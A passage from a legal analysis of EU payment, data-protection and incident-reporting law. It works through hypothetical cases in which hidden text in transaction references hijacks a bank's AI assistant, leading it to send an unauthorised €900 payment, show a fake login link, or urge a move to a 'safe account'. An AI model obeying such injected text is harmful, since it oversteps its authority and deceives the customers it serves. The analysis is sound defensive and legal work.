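| Thursday 10 December, 09:00 | Nothing yet, but the 24-hour DORA limit and the 72-hour GDPR period begin | DORA; GDPR |
| Thursday, as soon as possible | Notices to customers | DORA 19; GDPR 34 |
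| Thursday, 17:00 | Initial notification, four hours after classification | DORA 19; Regulation 2025/301 |
| Friday 11 December, 09:00 | Latest time for the initial notification if classification had taken longer but less than a day | Regulation 2025/301 |
| Sunday 13 December, 09:00 | Notice to the data protection authority | GDPR 33 |
| Sunday, 16:00 | Intermediate report | Regulation 2025/301 |
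| 13 January 2027 | Final report, if the bank sent the intermediate report on Sunday and never updated it | Regulation 2025/301 |
| 18 January 2027 | Final report, if the bank sent its last update on 18 December, when the assistant returned to normal | Regulation 2025/301 |
| Next half-yearly return | Fraud statistics | PSD2 96 |
| No deadline in variant B | AI Act report; generally 15 days for a high-risk system | AI Act 73 |

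Refunds have their own, very short deadline under payment law.

### Has the single reporting point become law?

The Commission has proposed a single EU entry point through which one incident report could serve several laws, including DORA and the GDPR. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on data protection and incident reporting is still a proposal. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that the plan would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach to 96 hours and require banks to notify the authority only when the risk is high.

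Several governments opposed the single entry point. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, refers to a paper in which Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden argued that it would not remove the differences between reporting rules. In October 2026 the Council agreed a negotiating position with one entry point in each Member State and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the Council supports the 96-hour deadline and that the current 72-hour deadline still applies.

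White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Parliament and the Council cannot start negotiating until Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes a pause in Parliament's work to a dispute within its largest political group. A bank that already planned for a 96-hour deadline would risk reporting a day late.

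### Which records to freeze

A bank cannot reliably recreate a manipulated answer afterwards, even with the same model, and the fake login page may disappear within hours. The bank therefore needs copies of both from the time of the attack.

| Record | What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved data | The transaction fields as the model received them, with the sender's account | Where the hidden text came from |
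| Prompts | The bank's standing instructions, the customer's question and the order of the full context | Whether the customer asked an innocent question |
| Model version | Name, settings, filters and time of the last change | Whether an update made the attack possible |
| Outputs | Every answer, including those that a filter blocked | Who received the fake request |
| Tool calls | Function, details, result and any refusal by the software | Whether the assistant did anything besides write text |
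| Authentication logs | Times, devices, elements used, codes and newly registered phones | Whether the customer or the thief approved the payment |
| Screens shown | The chat and approval screens as the app displayed them, plus a copy of the fake page | What the customer could have noticed |

The bank should preserve the screens separately because a log of the model's text does not show how the app displayed it. For example, a long and suspicious web address might have appeared as a blue button labelled "Log in". The bank can save the app version and the exact data behind each screen, then reproduce the screen on a test phone. It should also record who copied what and when, and calculate a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The model provider may hold further logs and delete them on its own schedule, so on the first day the bank should use its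 contractual right to the provider's help.

Under PSD2, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. The bank also needs evidence to claim that the customer was grossly negligent, and a log showing a correct password is not necessarily enough. In variant B, the saved screen may help the customer more than the bank, because it shows a request inside the bank's own app. Deleting it would leave the bank with even less evidence and could look like concealment.

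### How long to keep them

Data protection law prevents the bank from keeping everything. Article 5 of the GDPR allows it to store personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. The European Commission's technical standards on ICT risk apply the same limit to incident evidence and also tie the storage period to how critical the affected functions are. The assistant's logs can be highly sensitive, because a payment reference may reveal an illness or a trade union membership and often names someone who has never used the assistant.

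The bank can justify keeping a separate copy of the 1,200 affected customers' data, with restricted access, a written purpose and a date for deciding whether to delete it. If one of these customers asks for erasure, the GDPR allows the bank to keep the data it needs for legal claims.

Deciding how long to keep ordinary logs is harder, because a customer generally has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A bank that deleted all its logs after 30 days could lose the evidence before it heard of the theft, but storing 13 months of complete conversations from 300,000 customers would attract attackers. It seems reasonable to keep each payment's order, tool calls, approval screen and authentication log for the full 13 months, and to delete most conversations sooner.

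That rule alone would fail in variant B, because the conversation that exposed the password contains no payment. So the bank should also keep any answer that included an outside link or asked for credentials, along with the retrieved text that preceded it, for the same 13 months.

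## Refunding payments the customer did not authorise

When a customer reports a payment they did not authorise, the bank must normally return the money by the end of the next business day. It can then use its saved records to argue that the customer should bear the loss. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) confirmed in October 2026 that the bank must refund first, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent.

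### From consent to refund

Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. In variant A the customer asked only for a list of transactions, so the €900 payment is unauthorised. A clause in the bank's terms stating that customers accept every payment the assistant makes would probably not change this, because banks may not depart from PSD2 to the customer's detriment unless the directive expressly allows it. In variant B the customer gave away their credentials, but the thief ordered the €4,000 payment, so the customer did not consent to that either.

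Article 71 requires the customer to report the payment without undue delay after becoming aware of it, and no later than 13 months after the debit. For a payment debited on 9 December 2026, the last day is 9 January 2028. Some customers will type "I didn't make this payment" into the chat. A bank that presents the assistant as customer service would struggle to argue that the message did not count as notice. It should automatically send such messages to its fraud team, with the time of receipt. Otherwise, the refund deadline could pass before an employee reads the complaint.

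If the customer denies having authorised the payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment correctly, recorded it accurately and booked it to the account. The bank must also show that no technical fault or other deficiency in its service affected the payment. The bank therefore needs the records described earlier. An assistant that obeys a stranger's instructions is arguably such a deficiency. The Polish law firm Dudkowiak concludes that correct strong customer authentication alone no longer excludes the bank's liability.

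The refund deadline in Article 73 runs from when the bank notices the payment or hears about it from the customer, whichever comes first. In the attack on many customers described earlier, the bank knew by noon on Thursday 10 December that 40 people had lost €4,000 each. The bank would be unwise to wait for 40 complaints before preparing to return the €160,000 by the end of Friday. Article 73 also requires the bank to restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment, so if the missing €900 caused an overdraft, the bank must cancel the overdraft interest too.

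These rules protect consumers most, because a bank and a business customer can agree to exclude Articles 72 and 74 and to change the 13-month limit. A company that uses the same assistant may therefore have to prove more and bear more of the loss.

### The €50 rule and its exceptions

Article 74 determines how much of the loss the customer may finally have to bear. A customer who was careless, but not grossly so, can lose up to €50 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. PSD2 defines payment instruments broadly enough to include the login procedure for online banking. The €50 is meant to encourage customers to report a loss or theft quickly. The customer pays nothing, unless they acted fraudulently, if:

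- they could not have detected the loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment
- an employee, agent or branch of the bank, or an entity to which it outsourced activities, caused the loss
- the bank did not require strong customer authentication
- the payment took place after they had reported the problem

The third exception decides variant A, because the bank's software sent the €900 without authentication. Its wording also covers payments for which the bank lawfully used an exemption from authentication. A bank that lets its assistant make €30 payments without a fingerprint therefore saves the customer some effort but bears the risk of fraud.

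In variant B the first exception probably applies. The customer believed they were logging in to their bank and had no reason to think a thief now had their credentials. The bank could argue that the fake page's address made the theft detectable, but this argument is less convincing if the app hid the address behind a button.

No court appears to have decided whether an AI assistant can fall under the second exception, so what follows is analysis. Software is not an employee, and an "AI agent" is not an agent under PSD2, which defines an agent as a natural or legal person acting for a payment institution. But employees set the assistant up. If they left a known weakness open, their lack of action helped cause the loss, and the exception should apply. The bank would have a better defence if it had tested the assistant and the attack was new.

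The model provider fits the exception only if the bank has outsourced an activity to it. A software company that runs the bank's entire customer chat probably qualifies, because the bank would otherwise do that work itself. A company that supplies only a general-purpose model is a more doubtful case, and a developer that publishes a model for download performs no activity for the bank. The provider must also have caused the loss, for example by removing a filter without notice.

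These distinctions affect at most €2,000 in total for the 40 victims. The first two exceptions remove only the €50 charge. A grossly negligent customer can still be liable for the whole loss, although Member States may limit this liability if the customer acted neither fraudulently nor intentionally.

### The judgment in Tukowiecka

The October judgment, in Case C-70/25 (Tukowiecka, a fictitious name), concerned a woman in Poland who was selling something on an online platform. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), a fraudster posed as a buyer and sent her a link that was supposed to confirm the sale. It led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The fraudster used them to transfer about €700. She told the bank the next day, but it refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

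The bank argued that Article 74, under which a grossly negligent payer bears all the losses, released it from the duty to refund immediately under Article 73. The Court instead treated the refund and the final allocation of the loss as separate questions. If a bank could refuse at the outset, the customer would have to bear the cost and inconvenience of going to court, and the duty to refund immediately would be ineffective.

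Advocate General Rantos (2026) had proposed the same answer in March in *Conclusions de l’avocat général*, his non-binding opinion to the Court before it decided the case. He pointed out that the first Payment Services Directive, of 2007, contained no exception to the immediate refund. Lawmakers added one for suspected fraud while negotiating PSD2 and could have added another for gross negligence. The exception they chose has strict conditions, including a written report to a national authority. Rantos found it paradoxical that a bank should have to meet these conditions to delay a refund for suspected fraud, but could delay one for alleged negligence without meeting any comparable conditions.

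The Court limits the Article 73 exception to fraud by the customer, although the article refers only to reasonable grounds for suspecting "fraud", which a bank might take to include the phishing attack. In variant B, a saved log showing the fake login request would make it hard to justify suspecting the customer. The bank might have reasonable grounds if the log contained no such request and the money had gone to an account linked to the customer. It would then have to report its reasons to the authority, and it could investigate for a reasonable time before paying. It would not have reasonable grounds if it reported all 40 victims as suspects just to gain time.

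After refunding the money, the bank can claim it back if it proves that the loss resulted from the customer's intentional or grossly negligent breach of duties such as keeping credentials safe. Italy's government argued that the bank should be able to take the refund back directly from the customer's account. Rantos rejected this because the customer would again have to sue to recover the money. The Court's press release refers only to seeking reimbursement from the customer. A bank should therefore ask the customer for the money and go to court if they refuse.

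### When the customer reports too late

The refund still depends on timely notice. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (August 2025) explains when a customer who delays loses the refund. It concerns a French consumer who had a gold account with Veracash. The company sent him a new card, which he said he never received, and someone made daily withdrawals for several weeks. *Unauthorised payment transactions* (In Principle), a law firm's article, dates the withdrawals from 30 March to 17 May 2017 and his complaint to 23 May.

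The Court held that the customer must complain without undue delay after becoming aware of the payment, even if the 13-month limit has not yet passed. But if the payment came from a lost, stolen or misused payment instrument, the customer loses the refund only if they delayed intentionally or through gross negligence. The Court described gross negligence as a serious breach of a duty of care. Courts must examine each payment separately.

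Suppose the thief in variant B takes the €4,000 in four daily payments of €1,000. The customer sees each payment on the day it is made but reports none of them until the fourth. If the delay was grossly negligent, the customer could lose the refund for the first three payments but would still recover the last €1,000.

The *Veracash* ruling interpreted the 2007 directive, but according to *In Principle* it also applies to PSD2 by analogy. GA_P's *The CJEU clarifies the payer’s liability for delay in notifying* (2025) applies the ruling to the Spanish law that implements PSD2. Rantos likewise treats late notice as a second ground on which a bank may withhold an immediate refund.

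Banks that can no longer withhold a refund because the customer was careless with credentials may therefore argue more often that the customer reported the payment too late. They would need evidence of when the customer learned of the payment, such as a notification the customer opened. The assistant could complicate this if hidden text made it leave the thief's payment out of a list of recent transactions, because a customer who relied on that list would not yet know about the theft.

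### Do immediate refunds invite fraud?

CMS's *Unauthorised Transactions and Immediate Refunds*, written after Advocate General Rantos's opinion, sets out the industry's objections. The bank has to refund the customer first and then recover its money through slow and expensive litigation. It will probably pass the cost on to customers, who may also become less careful if they expect a quick refund. Rantos himself acknowledged that one business day is very little time to distinguish a dishonest customer from a negligent one, and thought that banks might restrict some payment methods or make them more expensive.

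The objection about litigation is serious for small sums. If a bank spent €1,500 on each lawsuit over €4,000 and won one in three, it would recover €1,333 per case on average and lose money. Some customers will also have spent the refund by the time the bank wins. On the day of the judgment, Money.pl asked in *Przełomowy wyrok TSUE. Banki będą pozywać klientów?* (2026) whether banks would now sue their customers. These figures suggest they would often have little reason to.

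Under the banks' reading, the victim had to bear the cost of going to court. The Polish court that referred the case had seen many claims by consumers whose banks refused a refund, but none by banks trying to recover one from a negligent customer. Holik-Zachwieja (2026), in *TSUE ws. nieautoryzowanych transakcji. Obowiązki banku*, sees the judgment as confirmation that Polish banks had for years unlawfully shifted this burden onto customers. The Brussels Times reports in *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026) that many Belgian banks also wanted to rule out gross negligence before they paid. The Belgian consumer organisation Testachats accused them of reversing the burden of proof.

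A spokesperson for the Dutch banking association said that the ruling concerns the timing of the refund and does not change who ultimately bears the loss (Nieuws.nl's *Banken bekijken gevolgen uitspraak bankfraude 'ieder voor zich'* (2026)). This also answers much of the worry about careless customers, since they can still lose the whole sum later. Customers could still invent claims, but the bank can check the conversation log within minutes to see whether they received a fake request.

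Banks should also check their standard terms. Two weeks after the judgment, Belgium's consumer protection minister called on some banks to change theirs because an advisory commission had found that these banks attached extra conditions to refunds for phishing victims (The Brussels Times, *Banks called out for strict phishing refund laws*, 2026).

### Can trusting the bank's own app be grossly negligent?

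The recitals of PSD2 describe gross negligence as conduct showing a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping credentials beside a card where others can easily find them. National courts assess the details, so results differ. CMS advises banks to define gross negligence in their terms. A definition may help to warn customers, but according to the recitals, terms that reduce the bank's burden of proof should be considered void.

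No court appears to have ruled on a customer who trusted a false message from a bank's own AI assistant. Decisions on other kinds of impersonation provide some guidance. Chambers' *Refund first argue later* describes a case against BNP Paribas that the French Court of Cassation decided in October 2024. The fraudsters posed as bank advisers, used telephone numbers identical to the bank's and created false urgency. The court held that such sophisticated tactics ruled out gross negligence. In Germany, by contrast, the Higher Regional Court of Oldenburg found a customer grossly negligent in 2025 after she followed a link in a phishing email that contained several warning signs. The couple who held the account had lost about €41,000.

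The customer in variant B has a good argument that their case is closer to the French one, and perhaps stronger. A cautious person who receives a suspicious email or call can check it by opening the bank's app, but this customer was already in the app. The EBA recommended in April 2024 that assessments of gross negligence consider how complex the fraud was, the victim's circumstances, whether the victim had reasonable grounds to believe they were dealing with a legitimate entity, and whether the bank could have done more to prevent the fraud. The last two factors clearly favour the customer, because the bank's software displayed the message and the bank could have blocked the link.

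The bank can reply that the customer had already logged in and should have wondered why they had to do so again. The link also took them out of the app, to a page with an unfamiliar address. If the chat displayed a warning that the assistant never asks for passwords, the customer ignored it. Clicking on the link because they trusted the app does not necessarily excuse everything the customer typed afterwards.

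The outcome probably depends on what the customer typed. If a password alone was enough to send €4,000, the bank failed to require strong customer authentication and can reclaim nothing, however careless the customer was. If the bank did require it, the thief must also have obtained a second element, perhaps a code from a text message that the customer entered on the fake page. If the message said only "Your login code is 482913", the customer could plausibly have believed they were logging in a second time. A message that said "Code to pay €4,000 to J. Novak" should have stopped most people.

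| What the records show | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| The fake request mentioned the customer's real transactions | The customer |
| The app displayed the link as a button and hid its address | The customer |
| The bank knew of the attack and left the assistant running | The customer |
| The chat warned clearly that the assistant never asks for passwords | The bank, to some extent |
| The customer entered a code from a message that named the amount and payee | The bank, strongly |
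| The customer had already read the bank's warning about this attack | The bank, strongly |

On this analysis, a customer who entered a password and a code described as a login code was careless at most. Gross negligence becomes plausible if the customer also ignored a specific warning or a message showing the actual payment. Even then, a court might hesitate to blame the customer for trusting an app that the bank had told them to trust. If the customer personally approved the €4,000 payment on the bank's approval screen, the bank may instead argue that the payment was authorised and that different rules therefore apply.

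### What the bank pays and can reclaim

The table covers cases where the customer is a consumer, did not act fraudulently and reported the payment promptly. In both columns for variant B, the bank required strong customer authentication.

| | Variant A | Variant B, ordinary carelessness at most | Variant B, gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund by the end of the next business day | €900 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
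| What the bank can reclaim | Nothing | At most €50, and probably nothing | Up to €4,000, or less if national law limits liability |
| What it must prove to reclaim money | Fraud by the customer | That none of the exceptions to the €50 rule applies | A serious breach of the customer's duties that caused the loss |
| Customer's final loss | €0 | €0 to €50 | Up to €4,000 |

The bank should not deduct the €50 from the refund. In Rantos's view, all of Article 74 applies only after the refund, so the customer receives the full €4,000 and the bank then claims any €50 it is owed.

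In variant A the bank has no realistic claim against the customer, who only asked a question. It could investigate whether the customer had planted the hidden text with an accomplice, but that suspicion needs evidence, such as earlier payments between the two accounts.

In variant B the bank should also try to recover the money from the account that received it. If it recovers €1,500, its remaining loss is €2,500, and it should not be able to claim more than that, even from a grossly negligent customer.

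## Payments the customer approved after being deceived

In variant C, the customer personally approved the €4,000 transfer to the supposedly safe account. Under PSD2, many courts would treat this as consent and refuse a refund. The PSR will entitle consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank to refunds, but not before the autumn of 2028. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether this right covers a false message that the bank's own software displays.

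### How much customers lose

The EBA and the European Central Bank jointly reported in December 2025 that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, largely because fraudsters had tricked them into making the payments themselves.

The two authorities do not appear to have published a total for 2025 yet, but some national figures are available. Payments identified as fraudulent in Ireland rose 27% to €179 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Losses came to €112.7 million, of which customers bore €84 million, or about 75%.

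### Does deception cancel consent under PSD2?

PSD2 requires a bank to refund a payment only if the payment was unauthorised or the bank carried it out incorrectly. A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud* notes that PSD2 has no redress mechanism for payers who authorise a payment because a fraudster impersonated someone else. A deceived customer can still argue that they never really consented, because PSD2 makes authorisation depend on consent but does not define consent.

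The fullest comparison of national approaches is van Praag, Steennot, Eidsand Kjørven and colleagues' *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2025), which covers the law up to April 2025. It describes three possible meanings of consent:

- The customer told the bank to send a certain amount to a certain account, whatever the reason.
- The customer understood that their actions would cause a payment.
- The customer intended to pay this particular payee and for the right reason.

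The customer in variant C consented in the first two senses but not in the third.

Swedish dispute bodies and a Stockholm court lean towards the first reading, with a possible exception for physical threats. Danish dispute bodies take a similar approach, although a case before a Copenhagen court was challenging it in 2025. Norway, which applies PSD2 as a member of the European Economic Area, takes an approach more favourable to customers. Its financial complaints board treats a payment as authorised only if the customer knew they were starting a transfer to a third party. The board saw no reason to treat people who give their codes to a fraudster better than people who move money to a "safe account". In variant C, the Norwegian result could therefore depend on whether the assistant described the safe account as the customer's own or as belonging to a bank employee.

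Dutch decisions conflict. In January 2023, the Dutch Institute for Financial Disputes held that a payment was authorised because the customer had authenticated it. Its appellate body reversed this in September, because the customer had been tricked and had not intended to transfer any money. In December 2024, however, the Court of Appeal of Arnhem-Leeuwarden held that a bank may rely on consent given in the agreed form. Even the appellate body's decision would not clearly help the customer in variant C, who did intend to transfer money.

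Ordinary contract law also lets people cancel some agreements they were deceived into making. Van Praag and colleagues doubt that this helps customers against a bank, since the usual rule protects a party who neither knew nor should have known of someone else's deception. The customer in variant C has a better argument than most victims, because the deceptive message came from the bank's own assistant. No court appears to have decided such a case.

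### Claims that the bank should have intervened

If the payment counts as authorised, the customer may still argue that the bank breached a general duty of care under national law. Some courts think that PSD2 excludes such claims. In August 2024 the Commercial Court in Brussels rejected one, relying on Court of Justice rulings that national liability rules may not compete with those of the directive. Another chamber of the same court had accepted a claim in 2023, and that decision was under appeal in 2025. The European Commission stated in 2023 that PSD2 does not cover authorised push payment fraud, which would leave more room for national law.

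Dutch courts allow these claims but seldom uphold them. They generally require the bank to have actually known that something was wrong, and in the few cases customers won, they had reported the fraud themselves and the bank then failed to act quickly. If variant C reached many customers, the first victims would probably lose under this test, even though the bank's logs contained the whole deception. Later victims would have a stronger case once someone had told the call centre about the false warning.

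Customers of Dutch banks may not need to sue if they were deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, because the members of the Dutch Banking Association agreed in 2020 to compensate these victims. This voluntary scheme seems to have been the model for the EU refund that the Commission proposed.

### The refund for impersonation of the bank

The details below come from the compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated in April 2026. That text is the agreed basis of the position governments adopted on 29 October, but the final wording and numbering may differ slightly.

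The text treats a deceived customer's payment as authorised but fraudulent and gives it a separate refund rule, which largely settles the argument about consent. Under Article 49, a payment is unauthorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. This fits variants A and B. In variant C, the customer placed the order, so they would have to rely mainly on Article 59.

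Article 59 requires the bank to refund the full amount if all these conditions are met:

- The customer is a consumer.
- A third party manipulated them by pretending to be their bank, using communication channels attributed to that bank.
- The manipulation led to the payment.
- The customer told the bank without undue delay after discovering the fraud and reported it to the police.

The bank then has 15 business days from receiving both the notice and the police report to pay or give reasons for refusing. It can refuse only if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer, and it has the burden of proving either. Before reaching a conclusion, it must ask the consumer what happened, and it cannot treat silence alone as proof.

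A bank would struggle to prove gross negligence in variant C. Even if the approval screen warned that the bank never asks customers to move money to a safe account, the customer had two contradictory messages from the same app, one of them tailored to their transactions. The bank would have a better case if the screen had said that the assistant itself might be compromised.

The Portugal Brief points out that Article 59 does not cover payments made to someone posing as a relative, a courier or the police. Parliament had wanted to cover impersonation of any relevant public or private body, but the agreed text does not include this.

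The PSR will protect some victims of variant B less than current law does. Under *Tukowiecka*, a bank must refund first even if it suspects gross negligence. Article 56 of the PSR will let a bank with objectively justified reasons for that suspicion investigate for up to 15 business days before deciding whether to refund.

### Can a hijacked assistant be someone "pretending to be" the bank?

Article 59 clearly covers a fraudster who telephones from what looks like the bank's number. In variant C, however, the message comes from the bank's own system. The bank could argue that nobody impersonated anyone, because a stranger wrote a payment reference and the bank's assistant then gave bad advice. It could add that software, especially its own, is not a "third party".

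The customer can answer that the third party is the stranger, who used the assistant as a tool. A fraudster who broke into the bank's text-message system and sent a warning from it would be pretending to be the bank, even though the message came from the bank's equipment. A stranger who uses hidden text achieves the same result without a break-in, because the customer receives the stranger's instructions as the bank's advice.

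The phrase "communication channels attributed to" the bank covers a faked caller number because the customer's phone shows the call as coming from the bank. A chat inside the bank's app is even more clearly attributed to the bank. Article 59 also begins by requiring safeguards against fraudsters who "replicate and misuse" the bank's channels. A hijacked assistant is a misused channel, although a bank might argue that the fraudster must also have replicated something.

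The drafting history also favours the customer. The Commission's original proposal covered a fraudster pretending to be an employee of the bank and using its name, email address or telephone number. An assistant would have fitted that description poorly. Governments disagreed about whether the wording should be more precise or more general, according to a 2025 Council of the EU paper. The compromise text refers to the bank itself and to its channels in general.

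The bank's reading would also, oddly, require it to refund a customer deceived by a faked phone number, which it can hardly prevent, but not one deceived through the app it designed. The Court of Justice interprets EU law by its purpose and context as well as its words, so it would probably apply Article 59 to variant C. A court that read "pretending" strictly could decide otherwise.

Small changes to the facts could change the result. If the assistant quoted the reference as text from an unknown sender, that sender would not be pretending to be the bank. If the model generated a false warning without any outside text, there would be no third party. Theft would then be unlikely, because the warning would hardly contain a fraudster's account number.

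Customers may find it harder to prove the impersonation than to satisfy the wording of Article 59, because they see only the false advice, while the hidden text is in the bank's records. Article 59 puts the burden of proving fraud or gross negligence on the bank, but does not expressly assign the burden of proving the impersonation. A customer should therefore save a screenshot of the advice and ask the bank to preserve the text that the model received.

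A bank can remove the doubt by stating in its terms that it treats a hijacked assistant as impersonation. Article 107 allows banks and Member States to offer more generous refunds than Article 59 requires.

### When fraud controls fail

A customer whose claim under Article 59 fails may still have a claim based on the bank's controls. Under Article 65, the payer's bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it lets the payment through despite such reasons, the payer bears no loss, even if they were grossly negligent, unless they acted fraudulently. The bank must prove that it complied.

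This rule could decide variant C. The bank may base its suspicion on transaction monitoring or "any other relevant information available", and its own servers hold a conversation in which the assistant told the customer to move money to a safe account, a well-known fraud scenario. The bank might reply that nobody had read the conversation, but the test is whether objective reasons for suspicion existed, which is a lower threshold than the actual knowledge that Dutch courts require. It remains an open question whether a log that no fraud system examines counts as "available".

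Article 83 requires the payer's bank to monitor each payment before executing it, and the payee's bank to do so before making the money available. The payer's bank must refund the payment unless it can show the customer that both banks did this. It will therefore need evidence from the payee's bank, which may be in another country, about a transfer that took a few seconds.

The same article limits the data that monitoring may use. Its list includes transaction history, device data and session data but does not mention chat content. A simple alert, such as "assistant mentioned a threat to the account", would probably qualify as session data or part of the log of software use that banks must consider. Copying every conversation into the fraud system would be harder to justify.

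The payee's bank also has duties under Article 69. It may withhold and return money if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and it must do so if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". If it breaches that duty, the payer again bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A single transfer of €4,000 to a private account would rarely give the bank clear and incontrovertible reasons. If a new account received 40 such transfers in one morning and the first victim's bank had already reported the fraud, the later transfers might.

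The customer normally claims the refund from their own bank. Under Article 78, that bank can then recover the money from another payment firm to the extent that the other firm was responsible.

### What online platforms must pay

Article 78 also allows banks to claim against hosting services, such as social networks, marketplaces and companies that store websites. A hosting service must compensate a bank for a refund made under Article 56 or 59 if illegal content it stored led to the fraud and the service has lost its protection under the EU's Digital Services Act. It generally loses that protection if it knows about the content and does not remove it quickly. Banks will usually have to report the content first to establish that the service knew about it, and Article 59a requires them to do so without undue delay.

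A bank could use this right in variant B if the company hosting the fake login page ignored a report and more customers then lost money. The right is of little help in variant C, where the customer was deceived through a payment reference and the bank's own chat.

The largest platforms and search engines must also obtain evidence that advertisers of financial services are authorised, and make best efforts to check it. The Commission will enforce these companies' PSR duties, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Telephone and internet companies must take measures against faked caller numbers and email addresses, but the text does not give banks an equivalent right to compensation from them.

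### Variant C under the old and new rules

| Legal basis | Probable result for the customer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| PSD2, where approval alone counts as consent | No refund under payment law | Whether national law allows a claim for breach of the duty of care |
| PSD2, where consent requires more understanding | €4,000 by the end of the next business day | What the customer believed they were doing; the bank may reclaim the money if it proves gross negligence |
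| PSR, Article 59 | €4,000 within 15 business days | Whether a hijacked assistant counts as impersonation; no gross negligence |
| PSR, Article 65 | €4,000, even after gross negligence | Whether the bank had objective reasons to suspect fraud |
| PSR, Article 83 | €4,000, even after gross negligence | Whether the bank can show that both banks monitored the payment |

Article 59 protects only consumers, but Articles 65 and 83 refer to payers in general, so they may also help a business whose employee believed the assistant.

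### When the new rules will apply

As of 5 December 2026, Parliament has not held its second-reading vote and the PSR is not law. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 27 November 2025, announced in the Council of the EU's *Payment services* (2025). Parliament's economic committee backed the deal in May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Berryman reports that the committee's chair promised to recommend the Council's text without amendments, so a rejection in the plenary vote listed for 14 December would be surprising.

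The PSR enters into force on the twentieth day after publication. The table uses 15 January 2027 as an illustrative publication date.

| Stage | Interval in the text | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Twentieth day after publication | 4 February 2027 |
| Refunds, monitoring, payee-side duties and platform liability | 21 months after entry into force | 4 November 2028 |
| Extended check of payees' names, and liability for getting it wrong | 27 months after entry into force | 4 May 2029 |

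Some news reports mention 18 months, which may be the period the text gives the EBA to prepare certain standards and guidelines. PSD2 will still govern an attack in December 2026, even if a court hears the case after the PSR applies.

### Who should pay?

Banks argue that they should not have to insure customers against every online deception. The European Banking Federation's position paper, EBF (2024), calls online fraud a social problem that requires action by everyone in the chain, including governments. Banks also argue that they cannot stop a fraudster from faking a phone number or buying an advertisement, and that making banks cover the losses gives the companies that could stop this less reason to act.

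To limit their liability, platforms argued during the negotiations that the Digital Services Act already governs their responsibility for users' content and protects them from a general duty to monitor it. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *A safe and future proof digital payments ecosystem* (2025), supported limiting bank refunds to cases where the fraudster impersonates the customer's own bank. It argued that payment firms should not be liable for fraud involving organisations they are not affiliated with and do not control.

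Consumer organisations, including the European umbrella group BEUC, have pressed for broader refunds. They argue that a bank can analyse millions of payments and spread the losses, while a victim may lose their savings in one transfer. Among van Praag and colleagues, most take a middle position. They would extend refunds to fraud that exploits trust in the payment system, such as when a fraudster poses as a central bank and urges the customer to protect their money. They would exclude romance scams and false investments, where the victim's misplaced trust is in someone else.

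The banks' best argument largely fails in variant C. The bank chose to let a model read strangers' text and to display the model's answers under the bank's name, so it had far more control than it has over a faked phone call. DIGITALEUROPE's reasoning about affiliation and control also points towards a refund.

The United Kingdom provides some evidence on what broader refunds cost. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms there have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud for domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. According to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, victims got back about £112 million in the first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in covered cases. At that rate, refunds cost roughly £150 million a year, or less than £3 per British adult, excluding the cost of handling claims and monitoring payments.

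The effect on fraud is less clear. The trade association UK Finance reported that cases of authorised push payment fraud fell 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5 million. Investment scams accounted for much of the increase. The fall in cases does not fit well with fears that guaranteed refunds would quickly make customers careless, though the rise in losses suggests that refunds alone do not stop fraud. Many British banks were already refunding victims under a voluntary code, so the change in October 2024 was smaller than it would be in most EU countries.

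The British scheme also avoids the difficulty with hijacked assistants. As van Praag and colleagues explain, it covers consumers who pay the wrong person, or pay for a purpose other than the one they intended, because of someone's dishonest conduct, regardless of whom the fraudster imitated, if anyone. Article 108 of the PSR requires the Commission to review the scope of the EU refund within seven years of entry into force, which would be early 2034 in the example above.

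## Compensation claims beyond payment law, and recovery from the model provider

A refund returns the stolen amount, but an attack can also lead to a late-payment charge or a loss of privacy, and some customers get no refund. Customers may have other claims under contract, data protection and product liability law. For unauthorised payments, however, EU law largely prevents them from using national law to recover the payment itself.

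### What payment law excludes

The Court of Justice of the European Union limited compensation claims under general national law in a September 2021 case involving the French bank CRCAM. A man who had guaranteed a company's debts to the bank objected to transfers that the bank had made without the company's authorisation. The Court held that customers who fail to report an unauthorised payment within 13 months cannot recover it under general national law either. The first Payment Services Directive had fully harmonised the bank's liability, so Member States could not keep parallel liability rules for the same event. The guarantor could still sue under national law because he was not the bank's payment customer.

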